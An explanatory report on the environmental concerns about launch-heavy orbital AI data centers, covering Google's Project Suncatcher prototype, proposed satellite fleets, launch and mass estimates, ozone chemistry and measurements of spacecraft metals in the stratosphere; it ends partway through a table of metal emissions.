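# Environmental concerns over launch-heavy orbital AI data centers

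## The Google satellite, the larger plans and the environmental objections

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of them, that does computing work on solar power. Under current proposals, they would run AI models. Technology companies like the idea because a satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time and would need no grid electricity, cooling water or land. Critics object to the launch and satellite traffic because rockets leave soot and gases in the upper atmosphere, satellites burn up there when they fall back to Earth, and those in orbit take up room that other spacecraft use.

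Google announced its research program, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025 and put a first prototype into orbit on 1 October 2026. SpaceX, Blue Origin and a startup called Starcloud have proposed fleets ranging from over 50,000 satellites to a million. The environmental objections are to fleets of that size. The prototype has almost no effect on the atmosphere, but it gives some idea of what the satellites in those fleets would be like.

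### What Google launched

The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator. Google built it with Planet, a company that photographs Earth from orbit, and a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched it from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026). The rocket also carried more than 100 other spacecraft, according to *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

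The satellite carries four Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, the chips that Google designed for machine learning and uses in its data centers on the ground. Solar panels supply up to about one kilowatt, roughly what a hair dryer draws. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time, while Сизов gives about 20. NPR attributes the limit to heat. A chip on the ground loses its heat to moving air or water, but in a vacuum the satellite has to radiate it away, so it carries heat pipes and radiators. Travis Beals, who leads the project, told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components. Their weight matters for the environmental question because every kilogram has to be launched on a rocket and come down again at the end.

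Getting the satellite ready took about three weeks. In the last week of October, engineers sent a first prompt to Gemma 4, a Google AI model they had loaded before launch, and got back a haiku about being in space. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called this the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The claim is specific to TPUs because Starcloud launched a spacecraft with an Nvidia H100, another data center chip, in November 2025 and ran an AI model from orbit, as NPR also notes.

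Google wants the prototype to operate for a year. According to Кадук (2026), *Google запускает в космос дата-центр для ИИ* ("Google launches an AI data center into space"), an article in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, it could stay in orbit for up to six years, including that working year, before burning up in the atmosphere.

Two more satellites should follow in 2027, with more power and laser links between them. On 19 November, Beals (2026) announced a launch deal with Blue Origin in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*. The satellites, each with about the capacity of one data center rack, would launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket no earlier than the start of 2029, according to Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026), which quotes Engadget.

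*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a design study by Google researchers, describes an example cluster of 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 km, all within 1 km of the central satellite. The distance between neighbors varies from roughly 100 to 200 meters. They fly this close to get enough bandwidth. Chips that share one large job need links of around 10 terabits a second, while commercial laser links between satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits a second. The type of equipment used in ground data centers can reach the higher rate, but it needs hundreds of times more light at the receiver, and the received power falls with the square of the distance because a laser beam spreads out.

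Keeping 81 satellites in a cluster would take little fuel, because each satellite follows its own free-fall ellipse around Earth and all the ellipses take the same time to complete. The cluster stretches and squeezes twice per orbit and returns to its starting shape. Earth's slight flattening disturbs this pattern a little, but a small adjustment to the cluster's shape cuts the resulting drift to under 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center.

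Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offer the 81-satellite layout as an illustration, and it could change. Their assumption of a five-year working life matters most for the environment. The team put a TPU in a proton beam and found that its memory began to malfunction at a dose of about 2,000 rad, while a shielded chip would collect about 750 rad in five years in this orbit. Accumulated radiation alone might therefore allow a longer life, though chips can go out of date before they wear out. With a five-year life, operators would have to replace a fifth of the fleet every year. For a million satellites, that would mean launching 200,000 and bringing down 200,000 annually.

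### The fleets that others have proposed

*Google is taking the data center race off-planet as companies pour billions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two applications to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites. SpaceX applied in early 2026 for up to a million satellites, and Blue Origin applied in March for a network called Project Sunrise. Starcloud's proposed fleet is between the two in size.

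| Company | Satellites in the plan | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to 1,000,000 | Applied to the FCC in early 2026; expects to begin deployment as early as 2028 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | Launched one test satellite in November 2025 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | Applied to the FCC in March 2026 |
| Google | 81 in the example cluster | Has one prototype in orbit; plans two more satellites in 2027 and a heavy-lift launch in early 2029 |

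None of the three large fleets exists. Several applications were still pending before the FCC in July, when environmental groups petitioned the agency about the fleets. TechNews' *太空資料中心環境代價大，科學家呼籲暫停發放許可* (2026) lists SpaceX, Blue Origin and Starcloud in its account of the petition.

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable, so ranking the companies' pollution by them would be a mistake. "Up to" a million satellites is a maximum that SpaceX has not promised to reach. Each planned SpaceX satellite would be considerably larger than the International Space Station, according to *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* (Tangermann, 2026), whereas each of Google's 2029 satellites would hold about a rack of computers. Google also wants its clusters of satellites to work as one machine, while Starcloud, according to Сизов, plans to fit each workload onto a single satellite.

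The companies also disagree about when putting data centers in space will become cheaper. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in January that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years. Beals told NPR that he does not expect it to be cheaper within five years. If Beals is right, there is time to study the atmosphere before the large fleets arrive, but Musk's schedule leaves very little.

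### Orbits, ozone and reentry

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most satellites fly. A satellite at 650 km circles the planet in a little over an hour and a half. In an ordinary orbit, it can spend about a third of each lap in Earth's shadow, where its solar panels can't generate power.

A dawn-dusk orbit avoids this problem. It passes nearly over the poles and follows the line between day and night, so Earth seldom blocks the Sun. An orbit tends to keep its orientation in space while Earth travels around the Sun, so without some correction the satellite would be passing over the noon and midnight sides of Earth after three months. Earth's equatorial bulge supplies the correction. The extra mass there slowly twists the plane of the orbit, and at a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns just under one degree a day, or one full turn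 a year. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous. According to the figure Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use, a solar panel in the right sun-synchronous orbit collects up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at middle latitudes on the ground. The satellite can also do without heavy batteries.

The stratosphere is much lower, roughly 10 to 50 km up. It holds most of the planet's ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms that absorbs ultraviolet light harmful to skin, eyes and plants. Ozone forms there in two steps. Energetic ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule, and each loose atom then joins another oxygen molecule:

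$$\mathrm{O_2 + light \rightarrow O + O}$$

$$\mathrm{O + O_2 \rightarrow O_3}$$

The second step in forming ozone requires another molecule to absorb the excess energy. Ozone also breaks down constantly, for instance when it reacts with a single oxygen atom to form two ordinary oxygen molecules. The amount of ozone in the ozone layer depends on the balance between formation and breakdown.

Left to itself, that meeting of ozone with a loose atom is slow. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged, and nitric oxide, one of the nitrogen oxides (NOx), does this to the destruction of ozone:

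$$\mathrm{NO + O_3 \rightarrow NO_2 + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{NO_2 + O \rightarrow NO + O_2}$$

Nitric oxide cancels out when the two reactions are added together. One ozone molecule and one oxygen atom have become two ordinary oxygen molecules, and the nitric oxide can repeat the cycle. Chlorine goes through the same kind of cycle, and a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a compound that doesn't react with ozone. Refrigerants and spray-can gases thinned the ozone layer this way in the twentieth century. Because of these cycles, a small tonnage is not enough reason to dismiss a pollutant in the stratosphere.

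Particles do their damage less directly. Compounds that lock up chlorine react on the surface of alumina (aluminum oxide), which frees the chlorine. Black carbon (soot) absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which changes the winds and the speed of the ozone reactions. Both can stay in the stratosphere for a long time because there is no rain to wash them out and the air mixes only slowly with the air below. In the lower air, rain removes particles within days or weeks.

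Rockets fly through the stratosphere during launch, and satellites reach it on reentry. Drag from the trace of air several hundred kilometers up gradually lowers any satellite that isn't using an engine to stay up. Gravity alone would keep the Google satellite in orbit, although Кадук credits gravity with bringing it down. Eventually the satellite meets denser air at more than 7 km a second. The air in front of it compresses and heats to thousands of degrees, the aluminum structure melts and partly vaporizes, and the metal combines with oxygen to make alumina. Most of this happens above the stratosphere, and the finest particles take months or years to sink into it.

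The same heat breaks apart nitrogen and oxygen molecules in the air, and some of the pieces recombine as nitrogen oxides. Reusing a rocket stage saves metal, but even a stage that lands in one piece produces these oxides during reentry, because they form from the air and not from the spacecraft.

### What the objections are about

The Focus article came out on 25 September, six days before the launch, and its headline included the claim that the technology threatens the ozone layer. Nearly all of the text concerns the satellite itself and draws on Futurism, an American technology site. Ozone comes up once, at the end, where Кадук cites unnamed "experts" as saying that large constellations of such satellites could release a great deal of pollution and endanger the ozone layer. The headline therefore links Google's launch to a concern that the text raises only about large fleets. The article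 also mistakenly says that Google would go on to deploy 80 full data centers. This presumably refers to the 81-satellite cluster, which the designers offered only as an example and whose satellites together make up one data center.

A single satellite accounts for far less launch activity than a fleet would. About 330 orbital rockets launched worldwide in 2025, according to Tangermann. Google's prototype was one of more than 100 payloads on a single rocket, so counting each payload equally, it accounts for about one part in 33,000 of a year's launches. The refrigerator-sized satellite probably weighs more than the average payload on such a flight. But even if it had made up a tenth of the total payload, its share would be one part in 3,300, and the rocket would very likely have flown without it.

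Кадук attributes the ozone statement to experts but names no scientist or study, and the article's only link for its account is to Futurism's preview of the launch. The statement could still be true, and other people had already said much the same under their own names.

In July, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the legal organization Earthjustice and other groups asked the FCC to pause approvals of orbital data centers, warning of "staggering levels of pollution", according to The News International's *Space datacenters could catastrophically pollute Earth, groups warn* (2026). IT之家's *亿万富翁想把数据中心“送上天”，科学家警告将造成生态灾难* (2026) describes a 29-page petition with 113 footnotes. The petitioners argue that more than a million satellites could endanger the climate, the ozone layer and human health, and could change the chemistry of the stratosphere. They say no company has properly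 addressed these risks. The petition is a legal demand for an environmental assessment and compiles other people's evidence. The sentence in Focus may derive from it, but that is a guess.

A quantitative version appeared only in November, too late to have been the source. Eloise Marais, a professor of chemistry at University College London, and the research fellow Connor Barker estimated what a million SpaceX satellites would add to the air. Tangermann reports that, by their estimate, emissions from launches would rise to more than 150 times the 2025 level, and nitrogen oxides from reentry to as much as 150 times. These figures assume the maximum number of satellites in SpaceX's application, so a smaller fleet would emit less. Marais and Barker could not estimate the metal pollution because SpaceX has not disclosed what its satellites will be made of. For the nitrogen oxides from Starship,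 the very large rocket that SpaceX is developing, they had to rely on earlier estimates for NASA's Space Shuttle. Marais told *Scientific American* that the information needed for such a calculation "isn't there".

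## Engineering estimates of how many launches are needed

The more often rockets fly, the more soot they leave in the stratosphere, and the heavier the satellites are, the more metal burns up when they come down. Any estimate of the damage therefore needs a launch count and a tonnage. Companies mostly describe their fleets in gigawatts or in numbers of satellites, but the conversion is simple:

$$\text{launches} = \frac{\text{computing power} \times \text{mass per kilowatt}}{\text{payload of one rocket}}$$

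Mass per kilowatt is the mass of the complete satellite, in kilograms, divided by the kilowatts that reach its computers. Dividing the number of launches needed to deploy the fleet by the satellites' working life in years gives the number needed each year to maintain it.

A one-gigawatt orbital data center, equivalent to a very large AI data center on the ground, would weigh 20,000 tonnes at 20 kg per kilowatt. Launching it would take 200 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, roughly what SpaceX intends for Starship. If the satellites last five years, replacing them would take 40 launches a year, or one every nine days, for as long as the data center operates, and 4,000 tonnes of old satellites would come down each year.

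All of these inputs are debatable, the 20 kg most of all.

### What a kilowatt weighs

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates the mass component by component in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). For each kilowatt of computing, Turyshev allows 5.6 square meters of solar panel and 2.5 square meters of radiator. With a small allowance for batteries, these weigh about 29 kg.

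Hotter radiators could be smaller, because the heat a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Raising the radiators' temperature from 77 to 127 °C would cut their mass by about 40%. But the chips must be hotter than the radiators for heat to flow between them, and processors slow down or fail at such temperatures.

The rest of the spacecraft adds more mass. For a 100-kilowatt satellite, Turyshev budgets 200–700 kg for structure, 300–2,000 kg for housing and cooling the computers, 80–500 kg for propulsion and 20–400 kg for radiation shielding. Including these parts, the total is 34–59 kg per kilowatt. A worked example with 20 computing satellites and four relay satellites averages 49 kg per kilowatt.

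Other engineers think much lighter designs are possible. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes stringing thousands of small computing nodes along a cable several kilometers long. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end, which keeps the cable taut without the weight of a rigid frame. Each node would supply 2 kilowatts and weigh 10 kg, or 5 kg per kilowatt.

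The solar panels take 2 kg of that and the radiator 5 kg, which leaves about 3 kg, or 1.5 kg per kilowatt, for the processors, communications, tether and shielding. An Nvidia DGX H100, a standard AI server, weighs about 13 kg per kilowatt, though that includes a steel case, fans and power supplies that a satellite could partly do without. The shielding is harder to account for. Bargatin and colleagues call for about 2 cm of water and aluminum around the electronics, and 2 cm of water alone weighs 20 kg per square meter. At that weight, 3 kg would cover a box 16 cm on a side and leave nothing for the contents, unless the radiator's 5 kg already includes some of the shield.

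*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a University of Austin design that reduces mass to about 9 kg per kilowatt by combining parts. Each thin panel has solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between. The radiator also supports the solar cells and accounts for about three-quarters of the panel's weight. A 150-tonne satellite would unroll to a length of 2.2 km and supply 16 megawatts. The chips, wiring and shielding weigh about 0.7 kg per kilowatt, roughly a twentieth of the DGX figure. Gaalema and colleagues assume that custom versions of all the components will be developed, including solar arrays with more than five times the power per kilogram of existing ones.

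Elon Musk's target is in the same range. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) quotes a statement in which he assumes 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt.

All of these designs exist only on paper. Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellite, is the closest thing to a mass-produced high-power satellite, and it is the best support for the 20 kg per kilowatt in the one-gigawatt example. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the current V2 mini at 575 kg and 28 kilowatts, while van Berkel puts it at 800 kg and 40 kilowatts. Both sets of figures give about 20 kg per kilowatt. SpaceX hasn't published the satellite's power, so both sources estimate it from the area of the solar panels and an assumed efficiency.

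The assumed panel efficiency matters for the next model, the V3, which van Berkel estimates at 2,000 kg. With panels that convert 30% of sunlight, it would supply 100 kilowatts, or again 20 kg per kilowatt. Gaalema and colleagues assume 18% and get about 60 kilowatts, which at that mass would be about 33 kg per kilowatt.

Van Berkel calculates that a V2 mini would need about 38 square meters of radiating surface to shed 40 kilowatts of heat, but in pictures the satellite appears to have only a third to a half of that. This may be because the solar panels are less efficient than assumed, or because they spend part of each orbit charging batteries for the night side. A satellite running AI chips in constant sunlight would need the full radiator area. So 20 kg per kilowatt is a reasonable middle figure for a mature design, but probably too low for the first ones.

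| Design or estimate | kg per kW | Launches for 1 GW | Launches per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tethered nodes, Bargatin and colleagues | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Integrated panels, Gaalema and colleagues | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| Musk's target | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Starlink V2 mini, estimated | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Lightest case, Turyshev | 34 | 340 | 68 |
| Example cluster, Turyshev | 49 | 490 | 98 |
| Heaviest case, Turyshev | 59 | 590 | 118 |

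The launch counts assume 100 tonnes per rocket and a five-year life.

### Payload and lifetime

Doubling the mass doubles the number of launches needed each year, and so does halving the payload or the lifetime. Mass matters most in practice because it is much less certain than the other two, with published figures that differ by a factor of twelve.

Payload is uncertain by about a factor of two, provided Starship works. SpaceX is aiming for 200 tonnes with later versions, which would reduce the 200 launches in the example to 100. Van Berkel estimates only about 50 by combining that payload with Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt. Actual payloads to a dawn-dusk orbit would be lower than advertised, because rockets gain no speed from Earth's rotation when launching to that orbit. Without Starship, launching one gigawatt would take about 1,200 Falcon 9 flights, each carrying up to 29 V2 minis,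 or about 17 tonnes.

Most designers assume satellites will last five years, and Scientific American gives five to six years before the chips need replacing. If satellites lasted ten years, replacement launches would halve to 20 a year, but the first 200 launches would still be necessary, and the chips would be very old by the end.

Early failures increase the number of launches needed, because technicians can't replace dead chips in orbit. If a tenth of the satellites fail each year, Turyshev calculates, the fleet delivers so much less computing over five years that its cost per unit of work rises by 27%. Making up the loss with extra satellites would take about 51 launches a year instead of 40, or about 63 if a fifth fail each year. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an economic study by the research group Forethought, allows for perhaps 38% more solar panels, cooling and other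 supporting hardware over five years.

Cowboy Space hopes to avoid part of the payload problem by building AI computers into a rocket's second stage, and expects a first launch by the end of 2028, according to Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers*. The empty stage would be part of the data center instead of dead weight, although it too would have to come down eventually.

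### The proposed fleets

SpaceX's application is for a million satellites, so the number of launches depends on how much each one weighs. If each weighed 2 tonnes, like a Starlink V3, the total would be 2 million tonnes, or 20,000 launches carrying 100 tonnes each. Replacing the satellites every five years would take 4,000 launches a year.

Press reports give much higher numbers, up to 77,000 Starship flights, or about 15,300 a year. These are the same estimate, since 15,300 flights a year for five years is 76,500. There were 324 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. Launching a million satellites on that many Starship flights would mean carrying about 13 per flight. Each satellite could then weigh up to about 7.7 tonnes with a 100-tonne payload, nearly four times as much as a V3, or about 15 tonnes with a 200-tonne payload.

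A satellite that heavy is quite possible. Pultarova (2026), in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*, writes that the data center satellites will be much larger than today's spacecraft. The tonnage also fits Musk's ambitions. At 100 tonnes each, 15,300 flights would lift about 1.5 million tonnes a year, and Musk has talked about launching a million. However, the estimate of 77,000 launches assumes both that the satellites are heavy and that SpaceX launches all one million satellites in its application.

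The number of flights also depends on whether SpaceX launches a million satellites in total or keeps a million in orbit. According to Pultarova, the companies' applications together cover more than a million satellites over the next ten years. Launching 100,000 a year would reach a million in that time, but if each satellite lasts five years, no more than 500,000 would ever be working at once. At 13 satellites per flight, this would take about 7,700 flights a year. The higher figure of 15,300 flights a year applies only if SpaceX keeps a million satellites in orbit.

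The same two weights give rough launch estimates for the other fleets. None of the companies has committed to either weight, and Blue Origin would presumably use its own smaller rocket and so need more flights than the table shows.

| Fleet | Satellites | Launches at 2 tonnes each | Launches at 7.7 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | 20,000 (4,000 a year) | 77,000 (15,400 a year) |
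| Starcloud | 88,000 | 1,760 (350 a year) | 6,800 (1,350 a year) |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 1,030 (210 a year) | 4,000 (790 a year) |
| Google's example cluster | 81 | 2 | 7 |

Even the lower estimate for Starcloud exceeds the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025, and its launches would use a much bigger rocket than most of those did. Google's cluster is so much smaller that two Starships could carry it.

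### Google's argument about launch prices

Launch prices would have to fall before anyone would pay for thousands of launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that the price could fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. They base this on a learning curve, a pattern seen in many industries in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% per doubling for over 40 years. Using the total mass SpaceX has launched as the measure of production, the team finds a similar fall of about 20% per doubling.

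They start from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in total and the price was about $1,800 per kilogram. After a total of $M$ tonnes, the price would be

$$\text{price} = \$1{,}800 \times 0.8^{\log_2(M/400)}$$

The exponent is the number of doublings since 400 tonnes. Cutting the price from $1,800 to $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes launched. At 200 tonnes per flight, that is about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year for ten years.

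The study gives 1,800 flights, but some reports give 1,600, and it's unclear where the lower number comes from. The difference matters little, because a fall of 20.4% per doubling instead of 20% would be enough to produce 1,600. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found rates from about 18% to 24%, depending on the price data and the starting point. With the same starting point as their estimate, a 24% rate would require about 500 flights and an 18% rate about 4,300.

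The headline of *Data centers dans l'espace*, a French news article (Rahmoune, 2026), presents 1,800 Starship flights as a requirement for Google's project to be viable. That is too strict, because the same curve gives $300 per kilogram with about 72% less mass launched, and the Google team still considers that price low enough to be interesting. The 1,800 flights would also include those carrying other customers' cargo, so they measure SpaceX's experience rather than the size of Google's fleet.

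The team thinks launch volumes are unlikely to grow this fast without large new constellations from other companies, and suggests that orbital data centers could be one source of demand. This is somewhat circular, since the data centers need cheap launches, which depend partly on demand from data centers. At 20 kg per kilowatt, 370,000 tonnes would amount to more than 18 gigawatts of computing. If the argument is right, launches will become cheap only after a great deal of the launch traffic that critics worry about.

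The curve has not matched prices very well since Falcon Heavy appeared, either. SpaceX now has over 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit. Even if each weighed only 260 kg, like the first generation, the total launched would be well over six times the 400 tonnes at the start, and the price should have dropped below $1,000 per kilogram. Forethought puts the present cost at roughly $1,500. SpaceX may be keeping the savings because it has little competition, and the highest estimates put its margins at up to 75%. Or prices may fall mainly when a new rocket arrives, in which case the next drop depends on Starship.

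The Google team's second calculation uses Starship's costs instead of the learning curve. The team estimates about $460 per kilogram without reuse, and $60 or less if each part flies ten times. At the lower cost, SpaceX could add a 75% margin and still charge under $250 per kilogram. The calculation relies on SpaceX's plans for a rocket that was still in testing when the team wrote.

### How likely the large fleets are

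Starship's early flight rate was far below these. From its first launch in April 2023 to the end of 2025, it made 11 test flights. Several ended in explosions, and none put a working satellite into orbit. At 180 flights a year, SpaceX would fly that many in about three weeks. It might reach that rate, since it launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month in 2025. The 15,300 flights a year in the press reports would be much harder to reach, since they would require 42 launches a day.

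Whether orbital data centers can compete with those on the ground depends on the cost of the satellites as well as the launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-like satellite would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year over five years. That is comparable to the $570–3,000 a year that American data centers pay for a kilowatt of electricity, but it excludes the cost of the satellite. Turyshev includes that cost and calculates that, at 40 kg per kilowatt, an orbital data center could compete with the buildings and electrical equipment on the ground only if building and launching the satellites together cost $250–1,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

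Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said in November 2026 that orbital data centers could be up to 100 times more expensive than ground-based ones, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. The Information's *Google Energy Chief* quotes Corio as saying, "Let’s explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial."

Costs a hundred times those on the ground are hard to reconcile with a mass-produced fleet. By van Berkel's figures, one gigawatt on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build, including chips. A hundred times the lower figure, spread over the example's 20,000 tonnes, would be $175,000 per kilogram, almost 50 times the Falcon 9 launch price. One-off experimental satellites can cost that much, so the remark may describe current costs better than those of the 2030s. It is still significant because it came from inside a company with a prototype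 in orbit.

Forethought is more optimistic. It expects orbital data centers to match the cost of today's ground-based ones within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, but doesn't expect them to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

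## Measurements of rocket and satellite pollution in the upper atmosphere

Rockets and satellites have been burning up in the atmosphere for decades, so scientists can look for their remains now, without waiting for the large fleets. Meteors supply many of the same metals, which makes spacecraft remains hard to identify. Grains of space dust constantly burn up at heights of 75 to 110 km, and their remains drift down into the stratosphere. To show that a particle came from a spacecraft, researchers have to find metals that meteors lack or contain in different proportions.

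### Metal in stratospheric particles

*Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of these particles made with a mass spectrometer, which identifies elements by the mass of their atoms. The team flew the instrument from Fairbanks, Alaska, in February and March 2023 on a NASA WB-57, a research aircraft that reached about 19 km on these flights. In winter, air from much higher up sinks into the polar stratosphere, bringing down material from objects that burned up there.

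The spectrometer analyzes one particle at a time. A laser vaporizes the particle and gives its atoms an electric charge, and the instrument then sorts them by mass. It analyzed more than 500,000 particles on these flights. Most particles that form in the stratosphere are droplets of sulfuric acid, and about half of them contain metal from meteors, typically a few percent by weight.

Metals from meteors occur in very steady proportions from droplet to droplet, because each droplet has collected the remains of many meteors. Murphy and colleagues found a large group of droplets with far more aluminum, relative to iron, than meteors would explain. Aluminum is the main structural metal in spacecraft. These droplets had no extra sodium, which is common in meteors but rarely used in spacecraft.

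Rarer metals make it much more certain that the droplets contain material from spacecraft. More than 200 droplets contained niobium, and their ratio of niobium to hafnium matched C-103, an alloy used in some rocket nozzles. The aluminum-rich droplets also held about 0.12 grams of copper per gram of aluminum, close to the 0.1 in an inventory of reentering spacecraft. These droplets contained more lithium in 2022 and 2023 than in older samples, probably because manufacturers have been using more lithium batteries and aluminum-lithium alloys. It is hard to think of another source that would explain all of these measurements.

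The team's best-known result is that about 10% of stratospheric sulfuric acid particles contain metal from spacecraft. The team multiplied two fractions to get this figure. Outside the polar regions, about half of the particles contain meteor iron, and on the Alaska flights about a fifth of the particles with iron also had extra aluminum. The uncertainty is plus or minus 7 percentage points, and the figure covers only particles wider than about 120 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). The 10% is a share of the number of particles, which are still mostly acid by weight.

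The droplets also give some idea of how spacecraft burn up. Aluminum from tanks and structures turned up in the same droplets as niobium from nozzles, which would be unlikely if the particles were small chips of melted metal. The metals probably vaporized and then condensed together in the cooling trail. Nearly all of these droplets also contained meteor metal, so the spacecraft material must have mixed with meteor dust on its way down.

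A few of the most aluminum-rich particles, unlike the rest, resembled the alumina in exhaust from solid-fuel rockets, so they may be direct samples of launch pollution. Most of the alumina mass in such exhaust is in particles more than a thousandth of a millimeter wide, which soon fall out of the stratosphere. Smaller particles could stay there and collect acid. A handful of particles is too few to establish how much exhaust remains in the stratosphere. They also provide little information about Falcon 9 or Starship, which burn liquid fuel and don't produce alumina in their exhaust.

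These findings do not measure ozone loss. Murphy and colleagues identified no definite effect of the metals. They think the particles might help ice clouds form, or might spread the stratosphere's sulfuric acid across more, smaller droplets, which would scatter sunlight differently. The metals are too scarce to affect chlorine chemistry significantly unless they act as catalysts.

The method can detect some new metals even if less than 100 kg a year burns up worldwide. SpaceX has not disclosed which metals its planned satellites will contain. Flights like these could eventually reveal some of them, but only after the satellites have started burning up.

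### The lithium cloud of February 2025

Winds spread spacecraft metal so widely before it descends to aircraft altitude that it can't be traced to a particular reentry. A German-led team traced some metal to a single rocket by observing it much higher in the atmosphere.

Early on 19 February 2025, the upper stage of a Falcon 9 that had launched Starlink satellites re-entered the atmosphere out of control over Europe. People saw a fireball, and pieces of the stage landed in Poland. About 20 hours later, Robin Wing and colleagues at the Leibniz Institute of Atmospheric Physics detected a cloud of lithium over Kühlungsborn, on Germany's Baltic coast.

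Researchers used lidar, which works like radar but with laser light. Physics World's *Rocket re-entry pollutes the upper atmosphere* reports that the laser shone at the exact wavelength that makes lithium atoms glow. The brightness of the returning light gives the amount of lithium, and the delay gives its height. Just after midnight UTC on 20 February, the signal at about 96 km jumped to ten times its normal level. Scimex's *Rocket re-entry is likely polluting our upper-atmosphere* reports that the lithium cloud extended from 97 km down to 94 km and remained in view for nearly half an hour.

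*Lithium Observations in the Mesosphere* (Gerding, Wing and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak at about 30 lithium atoms per cubic centimeter. That is an extremely small amount, but there is so little natural lithium at this height that added lithium is noticeable. The team usually found between 1 million and 5 million lithium atoms above each square centimeter of ground. If the layer were the same over the whole planet, its lithium atoms would weigh only about 60 to 300 grams in total. Meteors bring in an estimated 80 grams of lithium a day. One Falcon 9 upper stage contains about 30 kg, more than meteors bring in a year.

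To find the source, the researchers combined local wind measurements from a radar network with a global model of the upper atmosphere and calculated where the air had been 20 hours earlier. They traced it to a point west of Ireland, where the rocket stage had been passing at that time at an altitude of about 100 km. A separate calculation of hull heating suggested that lithium would begin to escape at a similar altitude, about 98 km, once the aluminum around it melted.

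The link between the cloud and the rocket is still somewhat uncertain, for two reasons. Gerding and colleagues saw other unusually high lithium readings in early 2025 that natural variation can't yet explain, so a high reading alone doesn't prove that a rocket passed by. The team also had to take the stage's exact path from the European Space Agency (ESA). *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (Vierinen, Knach and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as the largest uncertainty in linking the cloud to the rocket. Wing also worked on that paper.

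Vierinen and colleagues reviewed 43 videos of the fireball from meteor cameras, mostly in Germany. They calibrated 15 of the videos against the stars and used pairs of cameras to work out the paths of 30 fragments. The fragments separated into two groups, which were probably the engine and the fuel tank. The cameras tracked them from 85 km down to about 36 km, with most of the sightings around 60 km. A meteor radar network also detected echoes between 55 and 75 km from hot, electrically charged gas trailing the larger pieces.

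The team suggests using cameras and radar to determine the paths of future reentries. These instruments help less with the lithium cloud from this reentry, because the camera tracks begin more than 10 km below it and researchers would have to extend them upward.

The camera results show that the stage broke up mainly around 60 km, some 35 km below the lithium cloud, so the lidar probably detected the first metal to boil off and missed most of the rest. The material also changes chemically as it descends, and lidar can't detect all of it afterward, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2026). The cloud is good evidence that a particular rocket left metal at a particular height, but it can't be used to estimate the total metal released by that rocket, let alone by a year of reentries.

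### Spacecraft metal compared with meteor metal

Yearly totals have to be estimated indirectly instead. In *Space waste*, Schulz, Glassmeier and colleagues (2026) used records of the satellites and rocket stages that came down each year, estimated what they contained and assumed that a fixed share of each type burned up: 80% for satellites, 65% for upper stages and 30% for the large lower stages that drop away before reaching orbit. They assumed the rest fell to the ground.

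On these assumptions, about 1,590 tonnes of spacecraft reentered in 2024 and 890 tonnes ended up in the atmosphere. Meteors contribute about 12,300 tonnes a year, so the spacecraft total was only 7% of the natural one. Counting metals alone, it was 16%. The comparison looks very different for individual elements, shown here in tonnes per year:

| Element | Spacecraft, 2024 | Meteors | Spacecraft as a multiple of meteors | Spacecraft, with 75,000 satellites in orbit |
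|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 397 | 142 | 2.8 | 1,856 |
| Copper | 52 | 2 | 26 | 297 |
| Titanium | 36 | 8 | 4.5 | 184 |
| Niobium | 11.5 | 0.004 | 2,900 | 16 |
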